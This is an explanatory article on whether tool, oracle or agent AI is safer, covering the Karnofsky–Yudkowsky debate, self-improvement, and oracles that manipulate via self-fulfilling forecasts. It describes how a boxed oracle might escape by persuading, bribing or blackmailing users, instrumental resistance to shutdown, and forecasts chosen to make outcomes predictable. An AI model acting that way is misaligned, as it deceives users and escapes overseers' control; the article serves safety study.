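# Tool AI, Oracle AI and Agent AI: Which Is Safer, and What Self-Improvement Changes

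## What tools, oracles and agents are

Tool AI, oracle AI and agent AI are three ways to build and use an artificial intelligence system. A tool AI computes information or a plan and displays it, and a person decides whether to act on it. An oracle answers questions, and its designers intend those answers to be its only effect on the world. An agent chooses actions and carries them out to bring about some outcome. Researchers who worry about very capable AI have argued since 2011 about whether tools and oracles are safer than agents. They also disagree about whether any safety advantage would last once a system could improve itself or help design its successor.

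The argument over tools goes back to a phone call in May 2011 between Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. They discussed the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In the emails that followed, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published with the transcript, Karnofsky sketched a two-line program. One line passes a body of data and a hypothetical action to a prediction function, and the other prints the prediction. If the function were as good as human judgement and had better hardware and more data, Karnofsky thought the program would already be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking, even though it would only print predictions.

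A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky turned the sketch into two definitions. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given an existing data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score well on P. An agent executes A. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the advice. A self-driving car that acted on the same calculation would be an agent. Karnofsky preferred tools mainly because he saw no reason why a program that only reports its results would deceive anyone.

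The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a longer list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Katja Grace summarised that list for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool is "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", according to Bostrom's table, which a reader copied into the discussion under *Superintelligence 16*. Bostrom thought that genies and sovereigns differed only slightly, and that each type could more or less imitate the others.

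Karnofsky defined a tool by what happens after the calculation, whereas Bostrom defined it by the absence of a goal. One participant in that discussion used a third definition, anything that waits for input and does nothing by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, classed tools as oracles, and his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) renames them "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". Karnofsky had resisted that classification because the oracles he had read about were agents shut in a box, with aims of their own that people hoped to contain, and he thought a tool had no aims.

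### Models, rewards and goals

Most current systems are built on a language model, a large neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. The training procedure penalises each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the text that actually came next, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. It then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce this penalty. Developers usually then train the network on reward, a number that scores an answer or the result of a series of actions. This training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

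A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. An ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability given the action times its utility. A utility function is easy to confuse with a reward, which shapes a system during training. A system trained with reward doesn't necessarily contain anything like a utility function. Its behaviour alone can't show whether it does, since, as Karnofsky pointed out, one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps.

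A language model on its own returns text and stops. It can act with the help of a scaffold, which is ordinary code that sends the model questions and turns its answers into further steps. A scaffold might find a command in the model's text, run it, paste the result into the next question, and repeat until the job is finished. Tallinn described much the same arrangement in 2011, in which a trivial "master" program keeps querying an oracle and acts on the replies.

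The main reason for worrying about agents in particular is the idea of instrumental subgoals, which are useful for almost any final goal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom and lists the usual candidates: acquiring energy and computing hardware, saving time through faster software, and avoiding shutdown, since a system that is switched off cannot finish its task. Even a program with a harmless final goal, such as proving a theorem, has a use for more computers. The paper adds that theorists have proposed designs that would cooperate with being interrupted, but that nobody has yet turned these into practical guarantees for the most capable systems.

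The argument applies to goal-directed systems, meaning those that select outputs for their effects, whether or not anyone specified the goal. It does not directly apply to a system that would print the same prediction regardless of what that prediction caused.

### Four properties that come apart

Much of the disagreement about tools and agents comes from treating four properties as one. They often travel together, but they don't have to.

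The most visible difference between these systems is what they can output. The output may be a map, a paragraph, a command to a computer or an order to a stock exchange. Designers can also make it very narrow. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) mentions oracles restricted to "yes" or "no".

Karnofsky's definitions depend on whether a person stands between a system's output and its effect. This is a safeguard only as far as that person understands the output. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Armstrong considered a very powerful system asked to prevent human suffering. He observed that even a murderous plan would look more like a string of instructions to fund one laboratory and email a certain politician than like "kill all humans". Someone judging that plan would have to rely on the system's own summary of it.

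Goal-directedness can change while both of those stay fixed. A contributor to the *Superintelligence 16* discussion imagined a future Google Maps that gives drivers different routes to prevent traffic jams and learns from where they actually go. Each driver can still refuse the suggested route. But the service now chooses its suggestions for their effect on traffic, whereas the older version scored each trip separately.

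The remaining property is what training rewarded. Suppose two chatbots have the same interface and a person reads everything they write, but one was trained only to predict text and the other was also rewarded when raters liked its answers. Training pushed the second toward answers that raters like, which overlap with true answers but aren't the same. That is a reason to check whether the chatbot aims at approval, though it doesn't prove that it does.

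| System | What it can output | Person between output and effect? | Selects outputs for their consequences? | What training rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | A route on a screen | Yes, the driver | No, if it only scores routes for one trip | Often nothing: programmers can write the scoring rule |
| Chatbot | Text | Yes, the reader, though the text also influences the reader | Disputed | Predicting text, then usually answers that raters or automatic checks scored highly |
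| Coding agent | Commands, file changes, web requests | Sometimes, often only at the start and the end | Yes, at least within the task: it runs tests and revises until they pass | Predicting text, then usually success at tasks |
| Trading program | Buy and sell orders | No | Not if it follows fixed rules; possibly if it plans for profit | Nothing if people wrote the rules; often simulated profit if it learned them |

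Automated trading programs are hard to classify. A reader commenting on Grace's summary classed them as sovereigns, alongside self-driving cars, and noted that their failures had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The label fits in that they act without a person approving each trade, but it fits less well in that they can lack a goal. A program that sells whenever a price drops below some level doesn't estimate how its sale will affect the market, yet it can still lose a fortune. A system without instrumental subgoals can therefore still do harm, although it lacks the one route to harm that would get worse as the system became more capable.

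Grace sorted Bostrom's types by two of these properties, goal-directedness and human oversight, and found that tools fell into two groups. Most have a person overseeing them, but she could also imagine an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers and writes good popular science books without supervision and without aiming at any particular result.

### When answering counts as acting

Under a rival definition, many of the systems sorted here as tools or oracles are already agents. Genewein and colleagues grant that high-level cognitive ability can in theory be separated from agency, and they describe oracles in the usual way, as systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. But they count a question-answering language model as an agent if it interacts with a persistent world, with pieces of text as its actions. It can do less at a time than a robot or a coding agent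 and has less control over what happens, but they treat this as a difference of degree.

In a persistent world, meaning one that carries on between questions, an oracle's answer today can change what people do and therefore what they ask later. Genewein and colleagues argue that even an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction error has an implicit incentive to make the future easier to predict, and to nudge its users towards questions with more predictable answers.

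The conclusion does not follow from the definition alone. An oracle that is scored on each answer separately, with nothing carried over, gains nothing from getting easier questions later. Genewein and colleagues raise a similar possibility when they discuss "myopic" systems, which optimise only for immediate rewards and might avoid instrumental subgoals at least to some degree. The definition does show that a text-only system can still have a large effect. Whether an oracle has any reason to use that effect depends on what it selects for, and so partly on how it was trained.

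*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) uses a different distinction, between passive and agentic oracles. A passive oracle takes a query q and draws its response from a probability distribution that depends only on q. An agentic oracle also has a hidden internal state h, which can carry over between calls, and it may have access to an environment in some state e, such as a set of files or a database. Its response depends on q, h and e. Wang counts an oracle as agentic if it has autonomous goal-directed control, access to an environment, or both.

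These definitions disagree about ordinary products. A chatbot that answers from its weights alone, with no memory between questions, is passive by Wang's definition but an agent by that of Genewein and colleagues, provided its users go on living in the same world. A chatbot that chooses when to search the web is agentic by both definitions, but it still fits Karnofsky's definition of a tool, which requires only that a person read the answer and decide what to do. None of the three definitions is mistaken. Wang wanted to count the computing costs of a call and the risk of irreversible steps, so access to files matters more there than who reads the reply. But an argument that proves something about agents in one sense may not hold for agents in another.

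### Three kinds of self-improvement

Self-improvement is any process in which an AI system's work makes that system or its successor more capable. Cases differ in who makes the change.

In self-modification, the system changes its own code or weights. In 2011 Tallinn described an oracle that could predict the effects of changes to its own source code and hardware better than its developers could, and that then made those changes. Earlier in the same exchange, Karnofsky had objected that a sudden leap in AI need not involve self-modification. He wrote that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting themselves.

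A system can also propose changes and leave people to make them. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 repost of the passage on tools, suggested that this is how a tool would improve itself. It might output "I would decide to rewrite my program with code X", and nothing would happen until a human put X in. This step provides much less protection if the developer accepts each proposal without reading it.

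Automated AI research is broader and covers the work AI systems do to build other AI systems, such as writing research code, planning and analysing experiments, searching for better network designs or producing training data. A model can do all of this without changing itself, because the improvement appears in its successor. People may review every step or hardly any. Genewein and colleagues think weak loops of this sort are already running, and cite automated searches over network designs and AI-assisted chip design. They classify self-improvement by whether it improves code and designs, accumulated data, or the division of labour among many systems. This scheme is useful for forecasting, but for safety it matters more whether a person sees a change before it takes effect.

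In late 2026 developers mostly deployed their strongest language models as agents. Wang notes that deployed systems often combine pursuit of a goal with access to codebases, databases and the web. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI that year translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and autonomously found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They attribute the move towards autonomy largely to the cost and slowness of human review. The underlying models can still simply answer questions. Often the same model serves as both chatbot and agent, and the difference is the scaffold and permissions it has been given.

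## Software that reports instead of acting: Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky's case for tools began as an objection to the Singularity Institute's worry about a "hard takeoff", in which a machine becomes far more capable than people so quickly that nobody has time to react. He was willing to suppose that this could happen. But in his published exchange with Tallinn, he argued that a computer that could predict the state of the world after each possible action could report those predictions instead of acting on them. He saw no reason why such a design should be infeasible.

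He also thought it was the most likely design, because nearly all software already worked this way. In June 2011 he described existing programs as partners that make predictions and suggestions and help people explore them. People wait until they are very confident it is safe before connecting such a program to something that acts. He therefore treated the tool as the default form of AGI, and thought that anyone who expected something different should explain why. His 2012 critique, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, applies the same reasoning to specialised AI. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers aloud on television but could just as easily have displayed its best candidates with a score beside each.

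A person who sees a plan before it is carried out can also correct it, as drivers do with Google Maps. Karnofsky wanted people to have the same chance to review plans for gathering information, which some of his critics considered an action that could itself be dangerous. His tool works from a fixed set of data. If more data would help, it reports what to collect and why. Its developers can stop reviewing these requests in areas where the reviews have gone well.

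Karnofsky's other argument was about motive. Apart from boxed agents, the oracles he had read about were AIs with a utility function designed to make them want to answer helpfully, and he thought these were probably as hard to build as a safe agent. A tool needs no such design, because its instructions don't tell it to maximise anything through what it displays. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect such a mistake to be an attempt to deceive. If he was right, that matters for testing, because a tool's mistakes wouldn't become harder to find when people looked for them.

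Karnofsky told Tallinn that such a program would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried most about somebody using it to take control of the world. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people check their decisions. He doubted the value of the Singularity Institute's work partly because research on giving AI good goals would do little about a greedy user.

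### The program line by line

On 18 May 2011 Karnofsky expanded his two-line sketch into a short program. With simpler names, it runs as follows:

```
U = build_utility_function(request)
for each action a in A:
    outcome = predict(a, D)
    score = U(outcome)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_action = a
report(best_action)
```

In mathematical notation, the program finds the action a in A that maximises U(predict(a, D)), and then displays it.

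Suppose a town council asks how to reduce flood damage for under $10 million. The opening line turns this request into a utility function U, which gives high numbers to outcomes with little damage and very low numbers to anything over budget. Karnofsky thought this step only required understanding what the speaker meant as well as a person would.

The loop then goes through A, a fixed list of possible actions such as building a levee or moving houses. For each one, the prediction function takes the action and the data set D and returns the likely outcome. Karnofsky imagined that programmers would copy the human brain's method of prediction onto faster hardware. The program evaluates each action without carrying it out, which he compared to the way people can think through several courses of action without performing any.

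U gives each predicted outcome a score, and the program keeps the action with the highest score so far. The program is a tool rather than an agent only because its last line displays the chosen action instead of performing it. Karnofsky pictured an interface like that of Google Maps that would break the plan into parts and show predictions for different dates and assumptions. The council might look at the levee's effect in ten years if rainfall increases, decide that the levee protects the wrong district, and change the request.

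Karnofsky argued that only the prediction function had to do anything that existing people and computers could not. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn picked that one. Tallinn later wrote that by defining the program as an AGI, they had turned its prediction function into "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. He asked what would happen if somebody gave the program a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, which asks whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. He wanted to know what mechanism would prevent a program with powerful parts from doing something harmful while working out the answer. Karnofsky replied that the function was a calculation on given inputs, of a kind computers perform all the time. He thought the worry made sense only for a program designed to rewrite its own code or collect its own data.

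Karnofsky and Tallinn ended up disagreeing mostly about odds. As Tallinn summarised it, Karnofsky was at least 99% confident that the first AGI would be a tool of this type, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability of all of this being true below 10% because it required so many things to hold, and probably below 1% after considering the other evidence.

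### Four missing components

Yudkowsky accepted the program for the sake of argument and asked what its functions contained. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* lists four components that he called "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they worked: understanding the user's request, modeling the world, searching for a good plan, and explaining that plan to the user. Agents need most of these components too, so Yudkowsky thought that building a safe tool would take nearly the same people and research as building a safe agent, apart from the problems specific to self-modification.

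Yudkowsky began with the search, because Karnofsky's loop over all possible actions could never finish. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 plans of 100 words each. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. He suggested that one might build it with A*, a standard method that keeps extending whichever partial route has the lowest value of g + h, where g is the cost so far and h estimates the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, A* finds the lowest-cost route. When that is too slow, programmers can use g + wh instead, with a weight w greater than 1. This usually finishes sooner, but the route it finds may cost up to w times the minimum. Details of the algorithm determine which of the acceptable routes it returns.

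Knowing the exact result of every action doesn't remove this difficulty. Anyone can work out where a given series of turns leaves a Rubik's Cube. But it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A general planner faces much harder searches, so its answer will depend both on the request and on which plans its algorithm can easily generate. This hardly matters for a drive across town, but two proposals for the flood plan could score almost the same and differ enormously in everything the council forgot to mention.

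The Rubik's Cube example also counts against the idea of copying the brain's prediction method onto faster hardware. Yudkowsky pointed out that no brain produces 20-move solutions by ordinary human planning. People found them by studying the problem's structure and writing a program that used a different method. A tool that made better plans than humanity would therefore need to do original computer science and write code, and Yudkowsky thought this ability deserved respect even in a system that never modified itself.

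People may also be unable to check the explanation. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could recommend moving a pawn, but the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible continuations, with a numerical rating at the end of each branch. Or a planner might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer. In Yudkowsky's example, people can't even verify that the protein will fold into the predicted shape, so they have to trust the report.

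This is less of a problem when people can test a result without following the reasoning. Researchers can make the protein and see what it does to cells, and anyone can check a solution to the cube in twenty turns. People cannot test a plan to reorganise a country's economy this way, because its effects would be broad, slow and difficult to reverse. The chance to reject a plan matters most in such cases.

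### The cheapest cure

Yudkowsky objected to the obvious fix, which is to require the program to produce plans that its user can understand. He argued that this makes the user's understanding something for the program to optimise. The program then has to predict how a person will react to each possible explanation and choose among explanations on that basis. He thought showing someone a plan sounded much less innocent when described this way.

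He illustrated the danger with a case from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. One possible reply could describe a treatment that costs $20,000 and works nine times in ten. Another could be a warning that the patient will certainly die soon, with a stated reliability of 99.999%. The program predicts that the patient will believe the second reply, despair, and end their own life. That would eliminate the disease with certainty and at no cost, so the second reply scores higher on both success rate and price. It is a self-fulfilling answer, a prediction that comes true because someone reads it, so an auditor who checked only whether the program's predictions came true would find nothing wrong.

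Other scoring rules fail in other ways. A program scored only on whether the outcome is good, and not on whether the reader's beliefs are accurate, may deceive the reader to produce that outcome. If the score is the reader's happiness, the program could raise it by persuading the reader to take drugs. Yudkowsky objected that "just make suggestions" was an English phrase, and that every attempt he had seen to turn such phrases into mathematics had gone wrong somewhere. He didn't claim that any particular failure was certain.

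The example doesn't quite fit the program Karnofsky wrote. In his code, U scores the actions in A on the assumption that somebody carries them out, and nothing scores the effect of displaying a message. A message of despair isn't a treatment, so it never enters the comparison. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed out that the prediction function could be read in two ways. It might predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program outputs it. Only under the second reading could the program identify a gloomy forecast as a cheap cure.

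One commenter under Yudkowsky's reply thought Karnofsky had meant the safer version, in which the program replaces the real user in its model with one who always follows instructions, plans for that imaginary user, and shows the plan to the real one. If asked to make someone happy, it might still recommend drugs, but it would do so openly and the person could refuse. Yudkowsky called the suggestion ingenious in a certain sense but would not have used it literally, because what happens in a model with a false user can differ from what happens in reality, and because somebody would still have to specify how to report the plan and the reasons for it.

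A fixed display removes the incentive to manipulate its readers, but it may be unreadable for the plans that people most need to understand. Tuning the display to its readers makes it easier to follow but brings that incentive back. Much of the disagreement between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky is about how well a fixed display can make such plans understandable.

### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky thought software that reports instead of acting could achieve a lot. In the comments, he restated his proposal using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Yudkowsky had cited AIXI as a rare design precise enough for people to see that it would kill its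 users and seize control of its own reward button.

Karnofsky proposed running a practical approximation of AIXI as a tool. The program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects. Fixed algorithms, with no utility function driving them, would do the printing and answering. This was his reply to the charge that a tool is just an oracle under another name. An oracle with a utility function picks its answers to maximise something, whereas his program maximises only while it calculates. Its developers would read the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means. After many successful rounds, they could automate more of the process. He thought learning from such experiments would be safer than trying to prove a theory of safe AI before any AGI existed.

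Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's goals are defined over its own inputs, such as the signal from a camera or a reward button. Nobody knew how to rewrite its equations to refer to things in the outside world, like the patient's health. Its internal programs might represent the world as atoms, as quantum fields or in some way no person would recognise, so there was no simple way to print out what it predicted.

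Another problem was choosing which effects to report, since any action has too many to list. In Yudkowsky's example, a plan would free up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. A program will report this only if it has some information that people value music. He suspected that even ordinary human conversation depends on reasoning about consequences, but he called a planner whose thoughts could be translated without such reasoning "not unthinkable".

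Karnofsky replied that he had used AIXI only for its precision and wasn't recommending it. He said that Google Maps also has limited inputs and internal calculations he couldn't read, yet its route map shows him what he needs to know, and that software developers had repeatedly solved this kind of problem. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", where each person insists on a favourite analogy. His own example was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, which made the reasons for its predictions much harder to extract. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for understanding it, and asked for real examples of software that people had needed to prove safe before running it.

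One commenter suggested cryptography and the navigation code of the space shuttle. Another pointed out that encryption schemes with carefully checked proofs still fail, because the proofs apply only to idealised hardware. A third gave what seems the better reply to the Google Maps comparison. Human designers worked out that a line on a map explains a route well, but a tool for every subject would have to work out for itself what counts as a useful explanation in each.

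Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software is advisory. Computers reallocate memory without human approval, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the small part of software that interacts with them and overlook the rest. Programmers leave out human advice when it isn't worth getting, he argued. He conceded that he had tried to work out exactly what people gain by having a human approve an AI's suggestions, and hadn't got far.

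Four years later, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he then worked, published the longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that experts ignored the Singularity Institute because they had strong counterarguments, and his best guess was that these concerned the difference between tools and agents. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he saw no AI researchers answering it with anything like his argument.

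He had also learned more about machine learning. He thought an effective agent might be much easier to build than an effective tool with reinforcement learning, which trains a program on reward. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made it extremely hard to see why a program gave the answers it did. He had recognised both possibilities before but thought them unlikely. He now saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he didn't abandon it.

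### How the forecasts turned out

In his 2011 emails, Karnofsky expected people to build general intelligence by working out what intelligence consists of and writing the algorithm themselves. Trial and error could produce a superhuman chess program, he wrote, because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, but a program would seem to need a perfect simulation of the whole world to learn general intelligence that way. As far as he knew, even the best chess programs had come about mostly through people writing good algorithms.

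The chess evidence changed in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. The larger forecast also failed, because people built language models without first writing down what intelligence consists of. They wrote the training procedure, and the networks learned the rest. Karnofsky was right that nobody would build a perfect simulation of the world, but training the networks didn't require one. They learned a great deal by predicting human writing, and later learned by trial and error on tasks such as programming, where a computer can easily run an attempt and check the result.

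Karnofsky did better at predicting what the first very general systems would look like. Early language models printed their predictions, much as his two-line program would have, and didn't rewrite their own code. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, an online discussion from April 2023, when chatbots were still new, one participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing them. But the participant thought the writer Gwern Branwen, who had predicted that agents would outcompete tools, was turning out to be right, since developers were already turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could.

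In 2011 Karnofsky wrote that hooking Google Maps up to drive your car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Hooking language models up to act proved both easy and tempting, and by late 2026 developers had largely done it, using scaffolds much like Tallinn's "master program". Yudkowsky's forecast that programmers would drop human advice once its drawbacks outweighed its benefits has held up better.

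His own record is also mixed. He was right that strong planners would need to write code and that their reasoning would be hard to read. But he treated understanding requests and modelling the world as problems that specialists would have to solve mathematically. Training on text produced systems that could do both workably, though their makers couldn't explain in detail how they worked. In 2017 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had used a story to show how hard it is to give an AI a simple goal. In it, a machine told to fill a cauldron goes to absurd extremes to be sure that it is full. A commenter in the 2023 discussion doubted that a robot running a language model would do anything like this, since chatbots already interpreted most requests with a good deal of common sense.

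Yudkowsky could answer that he was mainly talking about safety. He argued in his reply that a planner's makers need to understand its mathematics if they want it to work the way they think it does and want to know what could go wrong. The success of language models shows that companies can build and sell a useful planner without that understanding, but it doesn't refute his argument.

Today's chatbots also differ from Karnofsky's program in how they report results. The last line of his program, the report function, was fixed code that nothing optimised. In a chatbot, the same network usually produces both the plan and the explanation, and developers have typically trained it to give answers that people rate highly. A person still reads the reply and decides what to do, as Karnofsky wanted, but his reason for expecting the display to be free of tricks no longer applies.

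## Oracles designed to have no reason to manipulate

Karnofsky hoped to prevent manipulation by having fixed code display the results. Most researchers who study oracles instead assume that the system writes its own answers and picks whichever ones score best. Its designers then have to find a scoring method under which misleading or steering the reader doesn't raise the score.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined how people might control an oracle far more intelligent than themselves. They distinguished methods that limit what the oracle can do from methods that shape its goals. Isolating the oracle limits what it can do, but people still read its answers and act on them. Shaping its goals means choosing a goal or reward such that it gains nothing by influencing its readers. They concluded that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted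 AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, list some ways an isolated oracle could still get out. It might persuade, bribe or blackmail its users, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers whose effects eventually lead to its release. Nobody knows how easy this would be, so they make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer leads to release and that release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward and can identify that answer will give it. To prevent this, designers can either change what earns the reward or remove the dangerous answer from the options.

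Neither step would make an oracle harmless, because honest answers can also help people who intend harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts in which a defender and an attacker can both read an AI's advice. It proves that, in a broad class of games where one side's gain is the other's loss, advice good enough to give the defender her best strategy every time also lets an equally capable attacker work out his. The AI in this model has no motive to manipulate anyone. The designs discussed below address only the danger that an oracle uses its answers to steer people.

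### A forecast that causes a bank failure

An oracle doesn't need to aim at escape to benefit from steering. Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast p of the chance that a bank will fail this year. Some depositors react by withdrawing their money, so the forecast changes the chance of failure to

f(p) = 0.04 + 0.96p²

A forecast of 0% leaves a 4% chance of failure. A forecast of 50% raises the chance to 28%, and a forecast of 100% makes failure certain.

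Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning prediction that alters what it predicts. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have read it, so that f(p) = p. For this bank, that means 0.96p² − p + 0.04 = 0, so the newspaper could print either 1/24 (about 4.2%) or 1 and be right.

Now suppose that the oracle's developers score it by squared error. They record the outcome as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and the loss is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The expected loss is

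(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The left-hand term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, and the right-hand term measures how uncertain the event is. If nobody reacted to forecasts, f would be a constant, and the oracle could reduce its loss only by reporting the true chance. A scoring method with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and the logarithmic penalty that developers use to train language models is another example. But once people react, the forecast affects both terms, and the oracle can also score better by making the event more predictable.

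| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0.0400 |
| 2.1% | 4.04% | 0.0392 |
| 4.17% (1/24) | 4.17% | 0.0399 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.2500 |
| 66% | 45.8% | 0.2890 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 0.1559 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The oracle gets the best possible score by announcing that the bank will certainly fail, because the announcement makes it fail. Even a correct forecast of 4.17% for a stable bank has a higher expected loss, p(1 − p), or about 0.04.

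The table also contains a smaller distortion. Among the low forecasts, printing 2.1% gets the best score, although the true chance is then just over 4%. A small change away from a self-consistent forecast barely reduces accuracy, because the square of the gap between forecast and truth grows very slowly from zero. But the same change makes depositors slightly calmer and the outcome slightly more certain, which improves the score by more than the lost accuracy lowers it.

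*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is the normal case. The paper proved that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. This can happen even when the world dampens the effect of a forecast instead of amplifying it. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, apart from extreme cases like the certain failure above. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the best-scoring forecasts were on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers.

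Economists and philosophers argued about public predictions long before anyone designed an oracle. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the debate to 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern doubted that a correct public prediction was possible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that at least one self-consistent forecast, which remains correct after people react to it, exists if their reactions change with the forecast without sudden jumps. The proofs don't determine which forecast to publish when there are several.

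Forecasts can also defeat themselves. If a government rescues any bank whose published chance of failure exceeds one half, a forecast of 90% may save the bank. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely this is for an oracle that financial markets trust. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an online essay, argues that attempts to make the world more predictable could do great damage even if they never produce a self-fulfilling forecast.

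One possible remedy is a different scoring rule. For forecasts with only two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistency as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react to it. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously with the true probability. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when that probability was near two thirds, and a few cents when it was near one half. They proved that every such rule has this flaw, and that no such rule exists for three or more outcomes.

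Such a rule would not save the bank by itself either. When there are several self-consistent forecasts, it still favours either the highest or the lowest of them. The newspaper could pick a rule that favours 4.17% over 100%, but then the newspaper would be deciding which future the oracle should favour. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits, which let the user investigate whether a forecaster has misreported, as a court might demand documents from a financial institution. In its model, proper scoring rules alone fail to prevent manipulation, but a simple class of other rules succeeds.

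### Whether training would find the best-scoring answer

The bank example shows which answer would score best, but a trained system might never find it. If an oracle starts near 4% and changes its forecast in small steps, keeping only changes that reduce its expected loss, it will settle at 2.1%. It won't reach the perfect score at 100%, because the forecasts in between have expected losses of up to 0.289, about seven times as large. It would go to 100% only if it started above 66% or could predict the effects of a panic.

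*Predicting perverse donors*, an online essay on self-confirming predictions, says the risk depends on how self-confirming the strange predictions are compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the AI can explore enough strange possibilities to find them. A more capable oracle would probably be better at exploring, so a weak oracle's clean record is little evidence of what a stronger one with the same scoring rule would do.

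A different way of training removes the incentive. Each year, the developers could retrain the oracle to match the failure rate that followed its last forecast, treating that rate as if the forecast had not affected it. Starting from 50%, the forecasts would fall to 28%, 11.5%, 5.3% and 4.3%, and then approach 4.17%. Any starting forecast below 100% leads to the same value. The procedure never compares a calm year with a panic to choose the more predictable one. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that several such procedures arrive at self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. With a different bank, there could be several self-consistent forecasts, including bad ones, and the starting point could determine which one the oracle reaches. The oracle still would not be choosing among them to improve its score.

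In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), people involved with a prediction machine argue over whether a system trained only to predict could end up causing its predictions to come true. Keeping the machine from representing itself, so that it can't plan around its own influence, may not be enough to prevent this. The machine could still learn that some published source of forecasts, which is in fact itself, is nearly always right, try to predict what that source would announce, and announce it.

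Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran early experiments on when learning systems pick up such incentives. They made the tests so simple that a system able to detect the incentive would almost certainly follow it. In one, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero, ignoring any effect on later rounds. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next round. The program can therefore make the next round easier to predict by accepting a larger error now.

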